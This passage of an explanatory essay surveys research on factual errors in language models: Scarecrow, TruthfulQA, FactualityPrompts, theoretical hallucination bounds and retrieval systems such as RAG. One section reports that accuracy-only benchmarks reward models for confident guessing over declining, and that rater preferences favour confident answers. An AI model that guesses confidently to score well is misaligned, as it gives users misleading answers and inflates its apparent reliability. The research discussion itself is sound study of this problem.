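3. Each worker marks the problem passages, assigns each to one of ten types, rates how serious it is and explains what is wrong.

The workers marked over 41,000 passages in 1,308 paragraphs. The main comparison covered two sizes of GPT-2 (117 million and 1.5 billion parameters), Grover (1.5 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion), all using nucleus sampling with p = 0.96. For each type of error, the team calculated the average share of a paragraph's words that workers had marked.

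| Type | Example | What happened with larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | Justin Trudeau is prime minister of Japan | fell |
| Commonsense | a spa sews a dress | fell |
| Incoherent | a husband draws a map on cheese toast | fell |
| Off-prompt | a text about dogs turns to dentists | no further fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3 |
| Bad maths | £1,000 equals $18,868 | no further fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3 |
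| Grammar and usage | "emoticons" for "emotions" | no further fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3 |
| Self-contradiction | a firm cuts staff but not hours | rose |
| Redundant | the same point in new words | rose |
| Needs Google | an official whom the reader can't place | most common in human text |
| Technical jargon | "photovoltaic" | most common in human text |

The rise in self-contradiction is less worrying than it looks. Dou and colleagues suggest that the smallest GPT-2 rarely contradicted itself because its text was too incoherent to make a clear claim. The increase in redundancy depends on how it is counted. GPT-3 repeated itself about as often as the smaller models, but its repetitions were longer because it reworded one idea over several sentences.

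The fall in commonsense errors supports Alexander's side of the dispute over GPT-3, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-3 was trained on different text from GPT-2 as well as being larger. Grover's results show that training text matters. Grover has the same size and design as the larger GPT-2 but was trained on news, and it made fewer encyclopedic, commonsense and coherence errors.

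Scarecrow's main weakness as a measure of factual accuracy is that workers were told not to look anything up. They used the "encyclopedic" label only for statements they already knew to be false. Anything they would have had to check, whether true or false, went under "needs Google". In an average batch of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, each read by ten people, workers marked about 14 encyclopedic errors and 483 passages that needed a search. They also seldom noticed the same errors. When one worker marked a word as part of an encyclopedic error, at least one of the other nine did so only 12 percent of the time.

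Scarecrow measured factual mistakes that an ordinary reader recognises without looking them up. A model that stops calling Trudeau the prime minister of Japan but invents a deputy minister instead will score better, even if it makes just as many false statements.

### How decoding settings changed Scarecrow's result

The team tried 14 decoding settings for GPT-3. Some of these used a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time the token appears:

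new score = old score − α × (number of times the token has already appeared)

With α = 1, a token that has appeared three times becomes e³ ≈ 20 times less likely relative to one that hasn't appeared.

With greedy decoding and no penalty, GPT-3 made more errors than the larger GPT-2 model did with sampling, although GPT-3 has over 100 times as many parameters. With greedy decoding and the full penalty, GPT-3 made the fewest errors of any setting, and workers marked about as many in its text as in the journalists'. So when two models use different decoding rules, either the larger or the smaller one can make fewer errors.

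One of the researchers checked the tie with journalists by rereading 80 of the marks on GPT-3's best texts and 80 of those on human texts. Weighted by how common each type was, 48 percent of the marks on GPT-3's text pointed to real errors, compared with 9 percent for human text. GPT-3 therefore had roughly five times as many real errors. This estimate depends on one person's judgment, but it shows that people told to look for errors will mark some that aren't real, even in good writing.

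### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans distinguished two reasons why a model gives a false answer. The model may not have learned its training text well enough. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 (the correct result is 152,643). Better learning should reduce such errors. Alternatively, the model may have learned the text well and repeated an error in it. They called this an imitative falsehood, a false answer with a high probability in the training text. Larger models should produce more of these because they fit their training text more closely.

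TruthfulQA contains 817 short questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Models answered with greedy decoding after a prompt containing six sample questions and answers. One sample question asked for the square root of banana, and its answer was "I have no comment", which gave the models an example of how to decline.

An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false about the real world, so "I have no comment" and irrelevant but correct remarks both count as true. The team separately scored whether an answer was informative. The last column of the table below is calculated from the models' published figures.

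| Who answered | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, told to avoid myths | 58.1% | 21.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 10.3% | 44.0% |
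| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 18.2% | 71.8% |
| GPT-2, 117 million | 35.4% | 12.4% | 56.4% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 20.8% | 69.0% |
| One person with internet access | 94% | 87% | 6% |

(GPT-Neo and GPT-J are open models similar to GPT-3, and Lin and colleagues treat them as one family.)

In all three families, larger models gave a smaller share of true answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest answered, falsely, that you will have seven years of bad luck.

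Larger models were less truthful, but the second column shows that the largest model in each family gave a higher share of answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did. The smallest GPT-3 gave true but uninformative answers to about 23 percent of the questions, and the largest to 2 percent. Larger models tried to answer more questions, and about four in five of their informative answers were false, about the same proportion as for small models. Larger models were still worse for users in one respect, because they gave fewer harmless, uninformative answers and more confident myths that could mislead.

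Similarly, the instruction to avoid myths nearly tripled the share of true answers but raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by only three percentage points. GPT-3 mostly replaced false answers with "I have no comment".

### Objections to the choice of questions

The most obvious objection is that the test was built to make GPT-3 fail. Lin and colleagues tried their first questions on the 175-billion-parameter model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they wrote another 380 without testing them. Because they filtered questions using only the largest GPT-3, the filtering alone could have made scores fall as model size increased.

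On the unfiltered questions, the average truth scores of the four GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest, were 0.378, 0.316, 0.258 and 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest model scored slightly higher than the next largest, but both scored well below the smallest. The filter therefore explains why the largest model came last, but only part of the overall decline. Scores in the GPT-Neo and GPT-J family, which was not used in the filtering, also fell with model size on these questions, from 0.384 to 0.287.

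Another possibility is that larger models had trouble with the wording. To test this, the team changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception. GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies came from the United States. In every family, larger models answered these control questions more truthfully. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning barely affected the scores, and the larger models in the GPT-3 and GPT-J families still did worse. These experiments are better evidence for imitation than the main result, because the control questions kept the same form but reversed the trend.

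Some questions also depend on a strict idea of truth. GPT-3 lost points for answering that a monkey's paw is a talisman that grants wishes, which is true in a well-known horror story. But the models also did badly when only the practical categories were counted. An outside checker disagreed with the answer key on 7 of 100 sampled questions, partly through the checker's own mistakes, but most differences between models are much larger than that.

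The comparison with people is weaker because the 94 percent figure comes from one participant, who answered 250 questions and could search the internet, while the models had to answer from memory. The questions also weren't collected from real users, so GPT-3's score of 20 percent doesn't mean that it was wrong four times out of five in ordinary use.

### Later models that reversed the trend

Lin and colleagues soon added results for newer models, including Gopher from DeepMind, a model from Anthropic, and InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. The downward trend did not hold in these families, where the largest models did better than somewhat smaller ones on a multiple-choice version of the test.

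Training had changed as well as size. Gopher's developers had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without this extra training, larger versions of Anthropic's model were less truthful than smaller ones, as with GPT-3.

The improvement was also slow. By a straight-line extrapolation, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score 48 percent, compared with 95 percent for a person. Lin and colleagues gave this forecast little weight because it rests on three data points, and they expected faster progress in practice.

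The multiple-choice format is also flawed, since a model may find the true answer just because it differs from several similar false ones. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a later post on the benchmark, recommends offering just one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher in this two-choice version, so the flaw probably didn't inflate earlier scores much. According to the post, large models such as GPT-3 showed the inverse trend when the test first came out.

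### FactualityPrompts: checking continuations against Wikipedia

TruthfulQA consists of direct questions, while GPT-2 and Grover had become known for writing longer passages. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) studied such passages with a test called FactualityPrompts. Its 16,000 opening sentences come from a fact-checking collection based on Wikipedia. Half are false, and half are true, such as one that lists shortness of breath as a symptom of lung cancer.

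A model continues each sentence. A program then discards sentences that contain a question, a first-person pronoun or no names, because they probably state no checkable fact. It calculates two measures for the rest:

- **Name error** is the share of names in the continuation that don't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. If a text contains ten names and four are missing from the article, the name error is 40 percent.
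- **Entailment ratio** is the share of generated texts that follow from the most relevant Wikipedia sentences, according to an entailment classifier. A text that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts counts as unsupported.

The team compared five models trained on the same text, which isolates the effect of size better than Scarecrow's comparison did. These are the results for true opening sentences, with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and with greedy decoding.

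| Parameters | Name error, sampling | Name error, greedy | Entailment ratio, sampling | Entailment ratio, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% | 2.0% | 14.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 2.9% | 12.9% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 11.8% | 31.9% |

Larger models were clearly more accurate by both measures, but the improvement in name errors slowed. With sampling, increasing the number of parameters about sixfold, from 1.3 to 8.3 billion, lowered the name error by 12 points. Increasing it another 64-fold lowered the error by only 7 more.

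The decoding method made about as much difference as a very large increase in model size. The 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding had a lower name error than the 530-billion-parameter model with sampling. Greedy decoding had hardly any advantage in the 2019 experiment on decoding, but the sampling there was much less random. Greedy decoding again caused loops. The largest model wrote that a film "was shot in the town of Endora, Iowa", then repeated the sentence until it ran out of space.

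Models made more errors after a false opening sentence than after a true one, and the gap grew with model size. The gap in name error was 4 points for the smallest model and 7 for the largest. After an opening that called the American series *Modern Family* a Dutch sitcom, the largest model added that it was the first Dutch series produced in HD. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at understanding and imitating the opening, whether or not it is true.

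### What the Wikipedia measures miss

Both measures are rough. A true statement counts as a name error if its names aren't in the chosen article, so even a perfectly accurate writer could have a high rate. Part of the improvement with size may come from larger models staying closer to the article's subject.

The name measure also misses errors that attach a name from the article to the wrong role. In a continuation about the crime film *In Too Deep*, the largest model listed Stanley Tucci as the drug boss Dwayne Gittens, a role LL Cool J played. Tucci is also in the film, so his name would normally be in its article and the measure would not count the mistake.

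People checked 200 continuations against Wikipedia to test the measures. The entailment ratio correlated at 0.81 with the judgments of one of the researchers, who spent a long time on each text. The correlation fell to 0.47 with a majority vote that also included two paid workers. The name measure did about as well. The researcher's judgments are probably the better standard, but the researcher had helped to design the measures.

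### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues also looked for a compromise between the accuracy of greedy decoding and the variety of sampling. Like delayed beam search, their rule allows more randomness at the start of a sentence than later.

Factual-nucleus sampling does this by lowering the cut-off of ordinary nucleus sampling with each token. For the t-th token of a sentence, the cut-off is

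pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here p is the starting cut-off, λ sets how fast the cut-off shrinks and ω is its lower limit. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the cut-off is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth. From the twelfth token on, it stays at 0.3. After a full stop, it returns to 0.9.

The lower limit keeps the rule from turning into greedy decoding in long sentences. The next table gives results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model after true openings. Diversity is the number of distinct four-token sequences across ten continuations, adjusted for length.

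| Decoding rule | Name error | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

Ordinary nucleus sampling with a smaller fixed p also reduced errors, but it produced more name errors than factual-nucleus sampling at the same level of diversity. A word's position in the sentence is only a crude guide to its risk of error, though. If a sentence begins with "In 1849", the date comes where factual-nucleus sampling allows the most randomness.

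Additional training had a larger effect, though training the 1.3-billion-parameter model further on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't help. Its name error was 52.5 percent. Lee and colleagues thought pronouns were one reason. A model learns little from a sentence such as "He served as a senator" if the name appears earlier in the article, in a part the model doesn't see. They put the article's title before every sentence and counted the training loss only on the second half of each sentence, where the facts are more likely to be.

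With ordinary sampling, the extra training lowered the small model's name error to 31.6 percent, below the 33.3 percent of the untreated model with 530 billion parameters. But the small model's entailment ratio remained lower than the large model's, at 7.6 percent compared with 11.8 percent. The method also suits this test unusually well, because both the training text and the evidence came from Wikipedia. In the largest model, the extra training and factual-nucleus sampling together lowered the name error to 14.5 percent.

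### Why size helped on one test and hurt on another

Lee and colleagues said their results conflicted with TruthfulQA's because TruthfulQA measures conceptual knowledge, while their own test measures factual knowledge. The two questions about cookies don't fit this explanation. Both ask for a place of origin, and GPT-3 got only one of them wrong. The difference is that many people believe a false answer to the question about fortune cookies.

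A simple calculation shows how this can reverse the effect of size. Suppose that a model has learned what its training text says about a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest. If a share a of the learned answers and a share g of the guesses count as true, its score is

score = s × a + (1 − s) × g

A larger model has a higher s. This raises the score if a is greater than g and lowers it if a is smaller.

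A test might consist of questions about the birthplaces of obscure composers such as Conti. The few texts that mention these birthplaces are nearly always right, so we can set a = 1. A guess is right one time in ten, so g = 0.1. The value of s might be 0.1 for a small model and 0.5 for a large one.

For popular misconceptions, suppose only 30 percent of the training text gives the true answer, so a = 0.3. Guesses are often vague remarks that TruthfulQA accepts as true, so g = 0.5. These subjects are common in the training text, so s is 0.4 for the small model and 0.9 for the large one. All these numbers are invented.

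| Questions | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure birthplaces | 19% | 55% |
| Misconceptions, vague answers accepted | 42% | 32% |
| Misconceptions, vague answers rejected (g = 0.1) | 18% | 28% |

The large model has learned more facts in every row, but it scores lower in the second row because the scoring credits the small model's vague answers. The last two rows match the pattern of GPT-3's results on TruthfulQA, where the share of true answers fell from 37 to 20 percent while the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 14 to 18 percent.

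The scores also depend on the mix of questions. If vague answers count as true, the large model scores 53 percent and the small one 21 percent on a test where 10 percent of the questions target misconceptions. The two models tie when that share is 78 percent. TruthfulQA consists almost entirely of questions meant to trigger misconceptions, while FactualityPrompts mostly tests recall of names from an encyclopedia, which the training text usually gets right and a model would usually fail to guess.

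Greedy decoding makes the decline on misconceptions steeper, because a model that has learned both answers will always give the more common one. Even with sampling, a model that had learned its training text perfectly would score 100 percent on the birthplaces but only 30 percent on the misconceptions. Raising that limit takes more accurate training text, which Gopher's developers chose, or training the model to give the true answer instead of the common one, rather than more parameters.

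## Why training and testing leave errors in fluent text

The hypothetical score of 100 percent on obscure birthplaces assumed that the training text contained every answer, which no real collection of text does. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) calculated a minimum rate at which a model should then make false statements. This minimum holds for any network design and any number of parameters. It applies most directly to models like GPT-2 and the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text.

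### Facts without a pattern

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from a rule. A model can use a rule learned from other numbers to work out that 572 is smaller than 120,523, but not to determine whether Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday (one of Kalai and Vempala's examples) or when a stranger's birthday is.

Kalai and Vempala chose their other assumptions to favour accuracy. In their setting, every statement in the training text is true, each document contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and the model writes without a prompt that could mislead it. Any remaining errors can't have been copied from the training text, unlike the myths in TruthfulQA.

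The model also has to be calibrated. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 percent of those days. For a text generator, Kalai and Vempala group all the statements the model writes with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, for each group, that probability equals the average frequency of those statements in the kind of text the model learned from. The match has to hold for whole statements. Older models that predict each word from the previous two are calibrated word by word, but they mostly write gibberish.

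### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements giving somebody's birthday. In 2,000 of them, the person's birthday appears only once in the text, and in the other 8,000 it appears more than once. How likely is the next such statement from the same source to give a birthday that the training text lacks?

The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

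chance of an unseen fact ≈ facts seen exactly once / all statements = 2,000 / 10,000 = 20 percent

We can see why this works by removing one of the 10,000 statements at random. The rest of the text lacks that birthday only if the statement was one of the 2,000, which has a 20 percent chance. A new statement relates to the 10,000 in almost the same way as the removed one relates to the other 9,999, so the chance that the text lacks its birthday is also about 20 percent.

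The estimate divides by the number of statements, not the number of people. If the text mentions 1,000 people eight times each and another 2,000 people once each, two thirds of the people come up only once. They account for only 2,000 of the 10,000 statements, so the estimate is still 20 percent.

A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would be overconfident, because it would give them 100 percent of its probability although they make up only about 80 percent of the birthday statements in new text. A calibrated model has to give about 20 percent of its probability to birthdays that aren't in its training text, and nothing in that text shows which of those are true. Each person whose birthday is missing has one right date and 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years), so just under 20 percent of the birthdays the model writes will be false.

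These errors can occur even if the model learned the correct date for all 2,000 people whose birthdays came up once, because that number only indicates how many other birthdays the text left out. Closed-book tests showed that models also forget many rare facts they have seen, which causes more errors.

### What the bound guarantees

Kalai and Vempala's full result holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

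rate of false statements ≥ M − C − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

M is the Good-Turing estimate, C measures how badly calibrated the model is, F/H is the number of true statements divided by the number of possible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The result also requires that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

The third term is tiny for lunches or article titles, where almost anything one could invent would be false. For birthdays, F/H is 1/364, so the term is 0.82, too large for the theorem to guarantee any errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reduced the term to 2/364 in a new version of the theorem that also covers questions and training text in which people admit not knowing. But their allowance for chance is much larger, at (35 + 6 ln n)/√n. With 10,000 statements it comes to 0.90, so the theorem guarantees no minimum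 for the example above, and the 20 percent there is only an estimate. If the share of single mentions stays at 20 percent and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum is about 8 percent for a million statements and 18 percent for 100 million.

Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also delete duplicate documents, which removes some of the repetition. So neither a larger model nor more text of the same sort will necessarily help with facts that are mentioned only once.

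Miao and Kearns (2025) examined the relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. The strength of the relationship varied so much with the model and the data that they reported only its general form instead of fixed coefficients. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting which kinds of fact are prone to error than for predicting an error rate.

It also leaves some well-known errors unexplained. Published articles and court cases usually appear in many places, so few should be mentioned only once, and models should seldom invent them. Yet models did so often enough that a court fined lawyers \$5,000 for submitting invented cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the same parameters have to store much more than titles. They also see no statistical reason why a summariser must contradict its source, because a program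 could check the summary against the article and discard the mistakes, so the error that made Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" needs a different explanation.

### Judging statements and writing them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues wanted an explanation that covered more than arbitrary facts. They had asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. Their explanation compares writing statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid:

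1. Make a test that is half true statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half false statements chosen at random.
2. Use the language model as the judge. Accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements, and reject it otherwise.
3. Count the share J of wrong judgments.

They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2J − V/E − δ

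V is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their total probability in the source, so it is a weak measure of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of wrong judgment. Each false statement that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. True statements that the judge rejects lead to errors less directly. A calibrated model gives all the rejected statements together the same total probability as the source does. But it can give each true statement among them at most 1/E, so most of that total has to go to false statements.

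Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. With 364 false dates, the judge's cutoff is 1/364, so it rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so its error rate J is 0.5. With δ = 0, the inequality gives the model a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 percent.

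Ordinary training tends to keep δ small. If the accepted statements had too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a single factor and rescaling would lower the loss. Training is a search for such improvements.

The inequality links false statements to causes of error that researchers have studied for decades in programs that sort things into two classes. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can become good at detecting mistakes in them, but birthdays follow no such pattern. This largely explains why GPT-2's sentences were mostly grammatical while its dates were often wrong.

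A third cause is a model poorly suited to the task. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model processes the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP" rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted reliably. It would be no better, however, at guessing a birthday missing from its training data.

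### Why tests reward guessing

Developers now train their models further after the prediction stage, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that some false answers survive because most tests mark "I don't know" as wrong. A model therefore scores best by guessing, as a student would on such a test.

Suppose a model has an answer that is 50 percent likely to be right. A correct answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. If errors cost nothing, the expected score of a guess is

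0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Guessing is therefore better than declining, and this would be true even of an answer with a 1 percent chance of being right. The researchers propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the tester demands. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the expected score becomes

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1

Now declining is better. In general, a guess that is right with probability c has a positive expected score only if c is greater than t. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

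"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. The closed-book quizzes of 2019 and 2020 had the same fault, but TruthfulQA did not.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the Nature version of the paper, added an experiment in which four leading models of 2025 each answered 4,326 short factual questions from a collection called SimpleQA. The team then tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and declines if they disagree. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting one published score from another, so they may be off by a percentage point.

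| Model | Correct, without safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, without | Wrong, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed roughly one to two thirds of the wrong answers, but anyone comparing the models by accuracy alone would reject it. Without the safeguard, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent when the question included an instruction to guess if unsure. The model had learned nothing new, so a nine-point difference on such a test may reflect only how readily a model guesses.

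The team suggests stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It doesn't show how many of today's false answers result from such scores. Measuring that would require training the same model towards two different scoring rules. Most of the team had worked at OpenAI, and a company can decide which scores to train towards, so public leaderboards are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another source of the same incentive: people who rate answers for training often prefer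 confident ones to hedged ones.

### Whether declining to answer escapes the bound

Kalai and his co-authors agree with the obvious objection to "must hallucinate", that a model can say "I don't know". They describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can look up in a database of questions or compute with a calculator, and declines everything else. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise states that hallucinations are not inevitable, although accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no available answer.

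The inequality for writing and judging allows for this. Suppose the training text always gives a person's birthday, but the model always replies "I don't know". As a judge it still rejects the true date, so J is 0.5. The only reply it accepts is "I don't know", which has a probability of 1 in the model and 0 in the training text, so δ is 1 and the minimum error rate falls below zero. The model avoids errors by predicting its training text very badly. The 2023 and 2025 papers both reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated after prediction training and less so after further training with feedback.

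The theorem therefore describes what prediction training leads to and doesn't limit what developers can do afterwards. But Das and Srivastava (2026) showed in *Innovation* that giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent hallucination. They defined a model's innovation rate as how much probability it gives to statements that are absent from its training text. A model that hallucinates must have a rate above zero, since the training text in this setting contains only truths. Conversely, a model with a rate above zero will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

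For example, suppose a model gives 5 percent of its probability to unseen statements, and one unseen statement in 1,000 is true. If the model can't tell which, it would write false statements about 4.995 percent of the time. More training text won't remove these errors as long as the model keeps making statements of its own. To avoid them, it has to repeat what it has read or make no claim.

This result depends on a peculiar definition of truth, as Das and Srivastava acknowledge. In the framework they share with Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything that can occur in the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia stated that Adriaan Pauw was born in Amsterdam but never that he was born in the Netherlands, a model that inferred the second statement from the first would count as hallucinating.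 The framework also assumes that a model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for statements a model can infer from its training text.

### Facts with a partial pattern

Most facts fall between birthdays, which are arbitrary, and arithmetic, which follows rules. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication of *The Shining* in 1977 as an example of an arbitrary fact. No rule determines that year, but anyone who knows that Stephen King's first novel appeared in 1974 and the film of *The Shining* in 1980 can narrow it to a few years. A name can also be a clue, as when BERT guessed Italian birthplaces for Conti.

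Such patterns reduce errors but do not eliminate them. If 20 percent of a model's statements concern unseen facts and it can narrow each one down to five equally likely answers, it will be wrong in 16 percent of its statements instead of nearly 20. To get down to 2 percent, it would have to guess nine out of ten unseen facts correctly. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that a model may hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day if it learns their habits.

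This leaves some room for scale, because a larger model may pick up weaker patterns.

### Proofs that every model is wrong somewhere

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a stronger claim. They argue that every language model a computer can run will hallucinate on some questions, whatever its training. Their proof uses the diagonal argument with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) sets out a version in steps. Every program is a finite text, so one can list all models and all questions in order. One then defines the "truth" about the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the truth about the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. With three models and two possible answers, it might look like this:

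| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **red** | blue | red |
| Model 2 | blue | **blue** | red |
| Model 3 | red | red | **red** |
| Truth as constructed | blue | red | blue |

The proof constructs a possible set of truths that contradicts every model on a list, so each model is wrong about at least one question, however long the list is. The argument is sound, but real facts, such as the capital of Australia, do not depend on what models answer. The proof therefore leaves open how often models fail on the questions people ask.

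Xu and colleagues and Kalai and his co-authors disagree less about whether hallucination is avoidable than their papers' titles suggest. They mostly disagree about whether a model that declines to answer has made a mistake. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between a model's output and the truth as a hallucination, so "I don't know" is an error whenever the right answer is something else, and the program with the database and the calculator would fail too. Kalai and his co-authors count declining as valid.

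*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which one fixed set of truths defeats every model on infinitely many questions. As its title indicates, the paper doesn't present this as a practical obstacle, since infinitely many errors can still be very rare. A model that is wrong only about questions number 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but only six in the first million questions.

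*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reaches the gloomier conclusion that, if the proof is correct, the practical aim should be to manage and disclose hallucinations rather than eliminate them. That may be sensible advice, but the proof is equally compatible with six errors in a million questions and one error in every two. The share of facts that appeared only once in the training text of GPT-2 and GPT-3 is a far better guide to how often these models would be wrong.

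## Search, human feedback and declining to answer, 2020 to 2026

If a model's training text never mentions a person's birthplace, adding parameters can't supply it. From 2020, developers therefore tried to find a document containing the missing fact and give it to the model before it wrote its answer. They also trained models further on people's judgements of their answers, and later worked on getting them to decline to answer when unsure.

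### Retrieval in REALM and RAG

Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to the model's input. In 2020, two systems made the search itself trainable. Guu, Lee and colleagues at Google published REALM in February, and Patrick Lewis, Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Facebook AI, published RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) in May.

Both systems turn the question x and every document z into lists of numbers. The better the two lists match, the higher the probability p(z | x) that the system gives to the document. RAG's documents were 21 million passages of 100 words each, cut from Wikipedia. It takes the best few passages, computes the probability of an answer y with each of them in the input, and adds up the results:

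p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over the retrieved documents z

In an example with invented numbers, a system looking for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti retrieves an article about him with a probability of 0.6 and one about Italian opera with a probability of 0.4. The model gives "Florence" a probability of 0.95 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second. The total probability of "Florence" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.65, compared with the 0.17 that BERT gave it from memory.

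Nobody has to tell the system which documents are useful. Guu and colleagues showed that training changes a document's score in proportion to

(p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) − 1) × p(z | x)

This is (0.95/0.65 − 1) × 0.6 = +0.28 for the article about Conti and −0.28 for the opera article. A document's score rises if it makes the right answer more probable than the average retrieved document does. REALM learned which documents to retrieve from ordinary text with words blanked out, before any training on quiz questions. For example, a page that mentions a pyramidion helps fill the gap in "The ___ at the top of the pyramid".

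A second version of RAG does the sum for each token instead of for the whole answer, so one sentence can draw on several documents.

On Natural Questions, REALM answered 40.4 percent of the questions correctly with 330 million parameters, and RAG answered 44.5 percent with about 600 million. The largest T5, which had 11 billion parameters but could not look up documents, got at most 36.6 percent. All three had trained on questions that overlap with the test. When Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel looked only at test questions with no overlap, RAG got 24.8 percent right and T5 got 9.4 percent. T5 did better than RAG on the duplicated questions, so retrieval helped most where memorised answers were no use.

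A system that uses retrieval can also be updated without retraining. The RAG team tested this by asking RAG who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. When RAG used the copy of Wikipedia from the matching year, it named about 70 percent of the holders correctly for each date. With the other year's copy, it named 12 percent of the 2016 holders and 4 percent of the 2018 holders. GPT-2 would have needed further training to learn that Janet Yellen had left the Federal Reserve.

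RAG always gave an answer, even when none of the passages it retrieved contained the right one. In those cases, it answered 11.8 percent of the questions correctly from memory and got the rest wrong.

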